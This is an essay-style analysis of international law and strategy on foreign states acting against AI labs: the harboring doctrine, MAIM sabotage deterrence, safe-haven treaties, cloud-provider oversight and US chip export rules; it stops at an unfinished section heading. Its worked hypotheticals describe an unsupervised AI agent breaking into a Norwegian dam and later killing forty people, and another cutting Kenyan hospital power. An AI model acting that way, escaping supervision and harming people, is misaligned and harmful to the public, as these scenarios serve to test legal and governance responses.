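In 2005 the Court decided a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought over Uganda's invasion. Uganda claimed self-defence against rebels based in eastern Congo. The Court rejected the claim because nobody had shown that the Congolese government was behind the rebels' attacks. It then said it had "no need to respond" on whether the law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Kooijmans and Bruno Simma thought the Court should have answered, and that a state could have this right even if no other state was responsible for the attack.

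Brunnée and Toope read both decisions as reaffirming the narrow rule from Nicaragua, while Deeks reads the Congo judgment as leaving the question open. Her reading fits the wording better. Since 2001, most governments have also come to accept that a private group can commit an armed attack. They still disagree about when the victim may respond on the territory of a state that did not take part in the attack.

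The Congo judgment also bears on hosts that are unable to act. Uganda claimed that Congo, then called Zaire, had breached its duty by tolerating the rebels in the years before the war. The Court held that Zaire's inaction in a remote border region did not amount to toleration. If a host's weakness can excuse it from responsibility, supporters of the doctrine must explain why the same weakness should expose it to bombing. They usually answer that the purpose of self-defence is to stop attacks, not to punish fault. Few governments beyond those that have relied on the doctrine have accepted that answer when the host is trying to act. Force has much wider support when the host knowingly helps the attackers, as the Taliban did.

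## Can the harboring doctrine be applied to a state that hosts an AI lab?

A foreign government could try to extend the harboring doctrine to AI by putting a private laboratory in the place of the terrorist group. Its argument would run as follows:

1. A private AI project threatens grave harm to people in other countries.
2. The host government knows about the project and the danger.
3. Other governments have asked it to act.
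4. It refuses, or it lacks the means.
5. Other states may therefore hold the host responsible, or act against the project on its territory.

A state that holds a host state responsible must identify a duty the host breached, while a state that uses force on the host's territory needs a right of self-defence. In 2001 the United States had grounds for both in the September attacks and the Taliban's defiance of Security Council orders. A government that fears an unfinished AI system cannot cite either an attack or such an order.

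### An attack that has not happened

Training a model is not an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to another country's rebels does not amount to an armed attack, and a training run harms people abroad less than a shipment of rifles does.

Some strategists would still treat certain projects as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the MAIM proposal, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, helped to write. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them, so trying to reach superintelligence first "can be considered an act of war". Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had called the threat to sabotage such a project "unilateral and coercive",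 and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression.

Current law does not support applying the harboring doctrine to a state that hosts an AI lab. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, not against a shift in the balance of power. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes. Even if they are right, a government that acted now could not rely on a rule that did not yet exist. Its case against the host state would be weaker still if a private company were building the superintelligence, because the company's project is not the state's act.

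Al-Qaeda also meant to kill people, whereas an AI company could do great damage abroad without meaning to. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because there was no proof that a missile fired and mines laid in the Persian Gulf were aimed specifically at American ships. Lawyers dispute whether the Court meant to make intent a general requirement. If it did, a runaway AI agent's crashing of a foreign power grid would not be an armed attack, however many people died.

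### Imminence when nobody knows the danger

Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to begin. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* dispute, in which the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer governments accept force against a danger that may develop later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said the reactor would produce bombs, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

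An unfinished AI system resembles that reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Lawyers usually keep "preemption" for action against an imminent attack and call earlier action preventive. By that usage, most sabotage of AI projects would be preventive. Hendrycks himself used "preventively" in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his summary of the original proposal.

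A looser test of imminence would help the threatened state. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, listed several factors for judging imminence, including the likely scale of the attack and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. If nobody could stop a superintelligent system once it existed, the last chance to prevent an attack would come during development. But Wright also listed the probability of an attack, and the evidence on that is poor. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic by default, notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service would know less than the developers do.

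### Knowledge, requests and refusals

By 2001 the Taliban could not claim ignorance of al-Qaeda, but a government may know little about its AI companies. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that China probably had more insight into American AI companies than the American government did. A formal request solves part of this problem, since a host that has received detailed evidence can no longer say it was not told.

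The host must also be able to carry out the demand. Bush told the Taliban to hand over named men and close camps. A demand to "stop dangerous AI work" doesn't give officials any comparably specific action to take.

A state's refusal to act is harder to interpret when it hosts an AI lab than when it harbors terrorists. The Taliban argued about evidence and custody, but they did not deny that someone had attacked New York. A government that refuses to close a lab may sincerely believe that the project is safe, and it may have better evidence than its accuser. The "unwilling or unable" test assumes that an enemy's attacks have already shown it to be dangerous. Without such attacks, calling a state unwilling would mean little more than that it was not convinced of the danger.

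### A lawful business in a civilian building

Security Council resolution 1373 requires every state to make terrorism a serious crime. No state has a comparable duty to outlaw AI laboratories, which pay taxes, employ people and may supply many of the host's ministries. Under the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, states should weigh the risk to others against an activity's social and economic advantages. A host can therefore refuse to close a useful laboratory and offer safeguards instead, but it could not reasonably offer safeguards instead of closing a terrorist camp.

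Even a state with a right of self-defence may attack only military objectives. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Al-Qaeda's camps met that test. A data centre that trains a commercial model and also stores hospital records is civilian unless armed forces use it or intend to. If they do, it may become a lawful target, but an attacker must still weigh the harm to patients. The possibility of a model someday helping design weapons is too speculative to change the building's status.

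The Taliban also had no way to strike American cities, whereas the United States and China are nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons do not rule out every attack of this kind, since India bombed what it called militant bases in nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2019 and 2025. But a strike on a great power's data centres would destroy assets its government may see as the basis of its future strength. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, notes that attacks on AI infrastructure may look more escalatory than intended because the infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

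### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its argument rests on the interests of rival states rather than on legal fault. A state that rushes towards superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and its rivals fear domination if it keeps control. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage may persuade each state not to try.

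The threatened responses escalate in steps. MIRI lists covert sabotage first, then open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down and shows it which actions will draw a response. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states explain these steps to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow some outside inspection.

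*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses governments on the view that they can be deterred, whereas terrorists and other private groups cannot reliably be. Hendrycks told Frazier that competition largely determines what AI companies do, and that people who want more safety should press their governments. A host government therefore answers for its private laboratories whether or not it directs them. It would also have to leave them partly exposed, because rivals must be able to see and disrupt a project for deterrence to work. Hendrycks argues for security that keeps out terrorists rather than the far more expensive kind needed to keep out a superpower. A government would have trouble explaining that policy to the companies it left exposed.

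The proposal treats the host state as a single decision-maker, which Delaney accepts is a simplification. In the United States, several private firms make the key choices, though he expects Washington to take more control if China begins sabotage. MIRI suggests a government may instead let its firms race ahead because it fears any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic that states are already approaching, and their recommendations concern keeping it stable. In the interview, Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" and said he was describing where the world might be later. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation and finds that the original paper defends both. The later essay supports his reading, since Hendrycks and Khoja write there that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if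 a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They endorse attacking some possible projects but do not call for an attack on any existing one.

Delaney also gives rough odds for the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that the threat depends on several uncertain steps.

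### Why critics doubt the threat

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a state can see enemy missiles coming and knows that it must respond. AI development has no such trigger, because companies improve their systems step by step. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, and they expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI replies that it might go much faster, and that a line so close to the danger leaves little time to respond.

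Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This argument works better when the threatened government controls its own hackers. A government that hosts a private lab has to give the lab's managers a specific order, which it cannot do if the threatening state has not said what would trigger a response.

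Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of AI projects. MIRI objects that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. The state could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would be a far more dangerous kind of coercion.

Sabotage may also fail. MIRI thinks it would usually just delay a project, since developers can restart from a saved copy of a model and spread their work across many sites. In the simulation exercises that MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them. Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are more vulnerable, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily and depend on fragile supply chains. Even if they are right about a single attack, they may be wrong about deterrence, which requires the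 host to believe that restarting would be hopeless.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja were answering, also objects that a state loses about as much by halting a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. This matters for the earlier condition for a host to restrain a company, *C* < *s*(*q* − *r*)*P*. Suppose the project is worth 100. If sabotage destroys only the project, *P* is 100, and if restraint means giving it up, *C* is 100 too. Since *s* and *q* − *r* can never exceed 1, the condition cannot hold, and the host does better to gamble. The condition can hold if the host need only forbid the riskiest method and may keep the rest of its AI industry. In the earlier example the right-hand side came to 45, so the host would do better to restrain the company if *C* were 30. Hendrycks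 and Khoja rely on something like this when they say that threats aimed at recursion would steer a rival towards safer methods.

The other way to satisfy the condition is to raise *P* by threatening things unrelated to AI, which increases the danger of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), another MIRI publication, rates the risk of war as high in a world held in check by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a government that has publicly promised to attack has also made it harder for itself to hold back.

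Other strategists propose reducing the fear that drives the threats. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the laboratory. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and hope to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

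### Is sabotage lawful if it stays below force?

A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force. A cyber operation that physically wrecks its machines probably is too, since most governments that have taken a position on the question compare a cyber operation's effects with those of conventional weapons. Operations that only slow a project or damage its data are harder to classify.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that some methods of cyber sabotage against China's AI development would not violate the ban on force and, depending on how a state used them, might not be prohibited intervention either. They conclude, in a chapter abstract that barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted in *Sabotage*, that a carefully designed operation could impede China's progress without violating international law.

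The part about force is plausible. The wider conclusion fits Britain's view of sovereignty in cyberspace but not that of France and the African Union, which would count the entry itself as a breach of sovereignty. Secrecy also limits the available excuses. The Charter requires a state to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and a state must normally announce countermeasures. A state that carries out sabotage anonymously does neither, although Hendrycks and Khoja consider it an advantage of MAIM that it works even if nobody identifies the attacker.

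The harboring doctrine adds nothing to a state's legal case for an operation against an AI lab in another country. If the operation is too slight to breach international law, the state doesn't need the doctrine. If the operation amounts to force, the doctrine helps only once an armed attack has occurred or is imminent. If the operation breaches international law but falls short of force, the state must justify it as a countermeasure or by a plea of necessity, each of which has its own conditions.

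### A duty to deny safe haven

The duty to deny safe haven, the less contested part of the counterterrorism model, applies better to AI projects. A treaty or a Security Council resolution could oblige every state to keep specified AI projects off its territory without authorising force, much as resolution 1373 requires states to deny safe haven to terrorists.

Such a duty would remove several troublesome premises. An accusing state would need to prove only that a project fell within the agreed description, not that it was likely to cause a catastrophe. No one would have to call a company an attacker. The host would breach its own duty by failing to act, so the law could still treat the company as a private business.

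The description would have to be much more precise than the word "terrorism" in resolution 1373. MIRI favours earlier and more visible lines than recursion, such as limits on making advanced chips or on how much computing power anyone may concentrate in one place. Officials can check such limits before a model exists, but the limits would delay some useful AI.

The Council set a direct precedent for notice and time to comply in 1999, when it gave the Taliban about a month to obey its order before sanctions began. An AI version could require the complaining state to submit its evidence to a technical body, which would ask the host to inspect the project and, if necessary, suspend it for a fixed period. A host without trained inspectors could ask for some. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, already invites states to help others that lack the laws or resources to comply. Offering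 help also avoids the main objection to the "unable" half of the forcible doctrine, which is that it punishes states for being weak.

Finance has a working model that uses neither a treaty nor force. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reviews countries' controls, agrees on plans with those that fall short and publishes a list of those under increased monitoring. In the worst cases, it asks members to restrict financial dealings with the country.

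The Security Council could probably claim the authority to impose a duty on states regarding AI, since in 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace even though no armed attack was involved. Because the United States and China have vetoes, the Council could in practice act only on a project that both wanted to stop.

Non-forcible pressure may also fail. Sanctions on the Taliban did not make them hand over bin Laden. An AI developer is more exposed to sanctions because it needs chips, foreign customers and often foreign investors, but a rich host could compensate it for some of those losses. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and they expect deterrence to provide that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further in 2023 and wrote that the members of a moratorium should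 be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by air strike. Members could consent in advance to enforcement on their own soil, but only the Security Council could authorise an attack on a state that never joined.

### One laboratory under both versions

Suppose a private laboratory in Canada plans a six-month run in which thousands of copies of its model will do AI research without human supervision. During an earlier test, one copy got into the control system of a Norwegian dam and left without changing anything. Norway sends Canada its evidence and asks the Canadian government to suspend the run until inspectors have examined it. Canada's experts think the danger is small, the company has broken no Canadian law, and Canada refuses.

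Norway could claim to meet every premise of the transfer argument, since it sees a grave threat, Canada knows about it, and Canada has refused a request. Norway still could not lawfully bomb the laboratory, because the intrusion at the dam harmed nobody, no one expects an attack on a particular day, and Norway could disconnect the dam from the internet. Most governments would consider a covert operation that disabled the laboratory's computers at least a violation of Canada's sovereignty, and Norway has no legal excuse for one.

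Suppose that the agent returns, opens the floodgates, kills forty people and begins attacking other dams, while Canada ignores Norway's calls. The effects are comparable to a military attack, and the attack is continuing. Norway could make a serious argument that the unwilling or unable doctrine applies, though it would have to overcome the objection that nobody meant to attack it. Even if the argument succeeded, Norway could do only what was necessary to stop the agent, which would not include destroying the company's other computers or striking the Canadian government.

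Under a safe-haven treaty, Norway could act before anyone died. Suppose Norway and Canada belong to a treaty that forbids unsupervised AI research above a stated amount of computing power. Once Norway files its evidence, Canada has 30 days to inspect the laboratory and must suspend the run in the meantime. If the inspectors find that people supervise the research, the complaint ends. If they confirm the violation and Canada still refuses to act, other members may cut off chip sales and cloud services and take countermeasures, and Norway never has to prove that the system would have escaped.

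If Canada had not joined the treaty, Norway could still invoke Canada's general duty to prevent harm, ask for consultations and restrict trade with the company. But Canada could spend months disputing whether that duty covers software, and the laboratory might finish the run in that time.

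## Which state answers when the company, the cloud and the users are in different countries?

The work behind one AI system can be spread over several countries, and Tran argues that this makes cross-border harm a normal result of how companies supply AI. Suppose a company is registered in Switzerland and its researchers work in India. It trains a model on servers in Chile, rented from a Japanese cloud provider, and runs the finished model on the same servers. A customer uses the model as an agent, and the agent breaks into Kenya's electricity network and cuts the power to several hospitals, killing patients.

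Switzerland is the company's home state, and India and Chile are host states. Japan is neither, though a Japanese firm owns the machines. If none of these governments directed or controlled the attack, Kenya has to argue that at least one of them neglected a duty to prevent it.

### The grounds on which a state may regulate

A state may make rules about an activity only if it has some connection with it. The usual connection is territory, which gives Chile power over the servers and India power over the researchers. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. In the Barcelona Traction case (1970), the International Court of Justice held that a company generally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. Under that rule, the developer is Swiss even if none of its employees work in Switzerland.

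Harmful effects can also give a state jurisdiction. In the Lotus case, a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule against it, because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship. Kenya could therefore make it a crime to attack its power network from abroad. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and some whose systems produce output used there. A developer that sells worldwide may have to satisfy several such laws at once. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes the EU, Chinese and South Korean rules as distinct approaches, not layers of a single one.

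The Lotus judgment also bars a state from enforcing its rules on another state's territory without permission. Kenya may charge the company's directors, but its police cannot enter the data centre in Chile unless Chile agrees.

The United States also claims jurisdiction based on the origin of technology. Its export law applies abroad to American chips and to many foreign chips made with American technology. In 1982 President Reagan's administration used this claim to bar European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality that would justify regulating the people who hold them abroad, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within months. The United States kept the claim and now relies on it to regulate data centres in Southeast Asia.

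### Several states with jurisdiction or control

The International Law Commission's articles on preventing harm place the duty on any state where people plan or carry out the dangerous activity, and on any state that otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. In the example, researchers planned the training run in India, it took place on servers in Chile, and Switzerland has jurisdiction over the company. The Commission gives priority to territory when claims to jurisdiction compete. Where several states have jurisdiction, it expects each to comply, and to act jointly where appropriate. So Chile would still have to comply even though Switzerland also has jurisdiction.

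Japan's link is the weakest. The Commission used "control" mainly to mean power over a place without legal title to it, as when South Africa went on running Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate. A Japanese company's ownership of servers in Chile does not give Japan that kind of power there. Japan does have jurisdiction over the provider, but if a Chilean subsidiary owns the data centre, Japan can act only through the parent company.

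| State | What it can know | What it can stop | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (company's registration) | The company's directors and accounts, and whatever Swiss law makes it report | The company's business anywhere, by orders to its directors | Supervision of its own company, though lawyers dispute how far this extends abroad |
| India (researchers) | The design of the model and the test results, if officials ask | The research, but not a run already under way in Chile | Due diligence over what people plan on its territory |
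| Chile (servers) | The data centre's operator and power use, and the size of the run if the provider reports it | The run, and the finished model while it stays on these servers | Due diligence over what happens on its territory, the clearest of these duties |
| Japan (provider's owner) | The provider's customer records, if Japanese law reaches them | The provider's service, by orders to the parent company | Probably little, unless it learns of the danger |
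| Kenya (harm) | The damage, and traces of the agent in its own network | The agent's access to that network | Reasonable protection of its own residents |

India's government is best placed to learn what the model could do. Chile's is best placed to switch it off, but would lose that power if the company copied the model to servers elsewhere after training. The customer who launched the agent may be in another country, whose government would have to act once it learned of the attack. Kenya's most useful first step would be to send its evidence to all of these governments.

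### Sharing responsibility

Article 16 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances, and the act must be one that would also be unlawful if the helper did it. The Commission adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong. Libya made this kind of accusation against Britain after American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli in 1986.

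Article 16 would rarely apply to a private AI project, because it covers help to a state, not to a company. A Chilean tax break for the data centre would not make Chile an accomplice. Article 16 could apply if Chilean officials had kept a state-owned data centre open for the attack on Kenya, knowing that the Swiss government had ordered it.

Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can bring a claim against any one of them, but it cannot recover more than its loss. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly governed the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining stripped much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead without the other two, and in 1993 Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars.

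Kenya would be in a different position from Nauru, because Switzerland and Chile had no joint administration. If Switzerland failed to supervise the company and Chile failed to check the data centre, those are separate breaches that contributed to the same deaths. The Commission judges each state by its own conduct and obligations. How much each must pay is less certain. The International Court of Justice said in 2022, when it set the compensation that Uganda owed the Congo, that one of several wrongdoers may sometimes have to pay for the whole injury and that in other cases a court should divide responsibility among them. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to pay for all the damage to the British ships, although somebody else may have laid the mines.

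### What a cloud provider can see

The duties of Chile and Japan depend heavily on what the Japanese provider can tell them. It knows who pays, which chips the tenant has reserved and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. That is enough to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose the Swiss company rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that:

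10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The provider has to guess the 40 per cent, so its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it could still tell that the run was far larger than a university project. Weeks of heavy traffic between thousands of chips would also suggest that the tenant was training a model rather than answering customers' questions.

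The cloud provider normally cannot see the training data, the code or what the finished model can do, because tenants encrypt their data, some rent whole machines that they run themselves, and contracts usually forbid the provider to look. It could not tell whether the 10,000 chips were training a model to predict the weather or to break into power networks. A tenant can also hide the size of a run by splitting it among providers, or hide its identity by renting through a reseller. The landlord of a colocation site, where customers install their own machines, may know little more than how much electricity they use.

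Researchers have proposed basing regulation on what cloud providers can see. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government set a compute threshold above which providers must keep records and report high-risk customers. They prefer this to controls on chip sales because a government can suspend a customer's access at any time but cannot easily take back a chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, would also have providers verify customers' claims and help enforce rules. Heim and colleagues describe confidentiality as a critical difficulty and international adoption as essential.

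Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) argues that the duty of due diligence under international law, where it applies, belongs to the state, which can meet it by regulating the cloud providers on its territory. How much a provider must do would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the infrastructure and the customer. The state could, for example, require providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend particular customers.

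The proposal would give a court something definite to examine. If Chile had never required data centres to record their tenants, it would struggle to show that it had made a reasonable effort, and if it had received a report and ignored it, its position would be even worse. But Luo is mainly concerned with hacking, surveillance and influence operations that fall short of force. People can carry these out with finished models, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so reporting rules that start at a high compute threshold would miss many of them. The proposal also does not settle whether the duty binds states in cyberspace.

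### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

The most important disputes over rented computing power concern Chinese companies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports May 2026 guidance that the restriction also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. But BIS had long advised that selling computing time was not an export.

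Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips, and that data centres there sold the computing power to China. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms.

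American officials first tried to regulate the cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Even if finalized, the rule would not have covered a Singaporean provider with no American parent company or American supplier of cloud services.

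Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted chips as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

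BIS issued its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs an American licence if they know the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. On the assumptions used above, that many chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ level, so the rule covers many projects well below the frontier.

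The rule covers chips already installed. If a Malaysian operator takes on a Chinese tenant above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that already had such tenants got 90 days to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a tenant from a third country counts if it trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre cannot or will not document its checks on customers, the law presumes that the chip seller knew of the forbidden use.

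WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law lets BIS restrict remote access to AI chips, since BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS also maintains that some rentals before its new rule were already unlawful, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

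BIS also uses the rule to hold host states to account. It says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. It immediately required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies. When it decides on licence applications, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

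Malaysia has no general duty under international law to enforce American export policy, so tolerating evasion is not in itself a wrong that would entitle the United States to take countermeasures. The United States can normally refuse to sell chips lawfully anyway, but import restrictions could breach its trade commitments, and it would then have to rely on an exception such as the one for national security.

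Malaysia's government has not fought the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan: "We will comply". But The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry had no details of operators' customers in China when the rule took effect. Operators had never had to disclose them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. The ministry plans to collect customer information through new disclosure rules, and a bill on data centres is due in 2027. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) counts 117 approved data centre projects that the government will have to notify, which suggests that a host state may not know much about what happens on its territory.

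Singapore investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, over possible false declarations about servers that passed through its ports on the way to Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That case concerns smuggling, which customs officers can detect by counting machines. Counting would not detect a Chinese company renting the same machines remotely, because the machines stay where they are.

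### Gulf campuses and data embassies

The United States has attached conditions to chip sales in the Gulf before the data centres there are full. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence for exports to the Emirates, except in transactions involving only certain pre-approved entities, as Holland & Knight notes. The Gulf states have accepted foreign supervision of the chips on their own territory in order to get them.

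A host state can also let another country's law apply on its territory. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement gives the premises protection like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. A 2018 law in Bahrain places foreign customers' data in the country's data centres under the law of the customer's own country.

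Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would let a foreign government run its own data centre in the country under its own law. An operator could also run one under that government's law, by agreement with it. In a third type, a "virtual hub", an ordinary provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, whose courts could make orders about the data.

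If the Chilean data centre in the example were such a hub under Japanese law, Japan would have legal authority over the servers and would find it much harder to deny a duty to Kenya. Chile would still have its own duty, because its agreement with Japan could not take away Kenya's rights and Chile would still control the electricity supply and the roads. But it would have given up the easiest way to find out what was happening inside. A careful host would make sure the agreement kept its right to inspect the data centre, or at least to suspend the service in an emergency.

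### Where should the main duty lie?

Existing law tends to hold the host state responsible, meaning the state where the servers are. Every training run takes place somewhere, so no run would escape supervision if every host state did its duty. But a state that hosts rented servers may gain little from a project and know almost nothing about it. A run may also end before officials find someone able to assess it, and the company can run the next one in another country.

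The home state can monitor the company wherever it rents computing power, and there is precedent for requiring it to do so. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a company to mine the deep seabed must have laws and enforcement to make it comply with the rules, even though the mining takes place far from that state's territory. But that duty comes from the law of the sea treaty. The UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights say that states are generally neither required to regulate their companies' activities abroad nor forbidden to. A company may also be incorporated in a state where it does little business. If the duty followed the company's real headquarters, as American chip rules do, it might fall on India instead of Switzerland.

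The argument for holding the provider's state responsible is that American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so one American law on customer checks could reach tenants in dozens of countries, including some whose governments have no AI officials. That law would also give the United States power over other countries' industries, which it might use for purposes other than safety. The rule of November 2026 shows the problem, because it depends on where the tenant has its headquarters and not on how dangerous its model is. Even if the servers in Chile had contained American chips, the Swiss company's run would have needed no licence under the new data centre control, however reckless it was.

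During the run, putting the main duty on the host seems the best of these options, provided the provider's state does not let confidentiality rules stop the provider from answering the host's questions. The host is less suited to controlling release, because once the company has downloaded the finished model, closing the data centre in Chile would not affect the copy. The Swiss and Indian governments are the ones with power over the people who hold it.

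## Can governments legally and practically stop their own AI labs?

Most frontier developers work under the law of the United States or China, so the value of pressing a host state depends largely on what those two governments can order their companies to do. An order to stop could aim at any of three acts:

- blocking a release, so that customers cannot use a finished model;
- stopping a training run while the company is still making the model;
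- stopping internal use, where the company's own staff and software work with a model that customers may never see.

Most existing government powers over AI labs apply to releases, but a foreign government that fears AI systems doing AI research without supervision cares much more about training and internal use.

### The order of 12 June 2026

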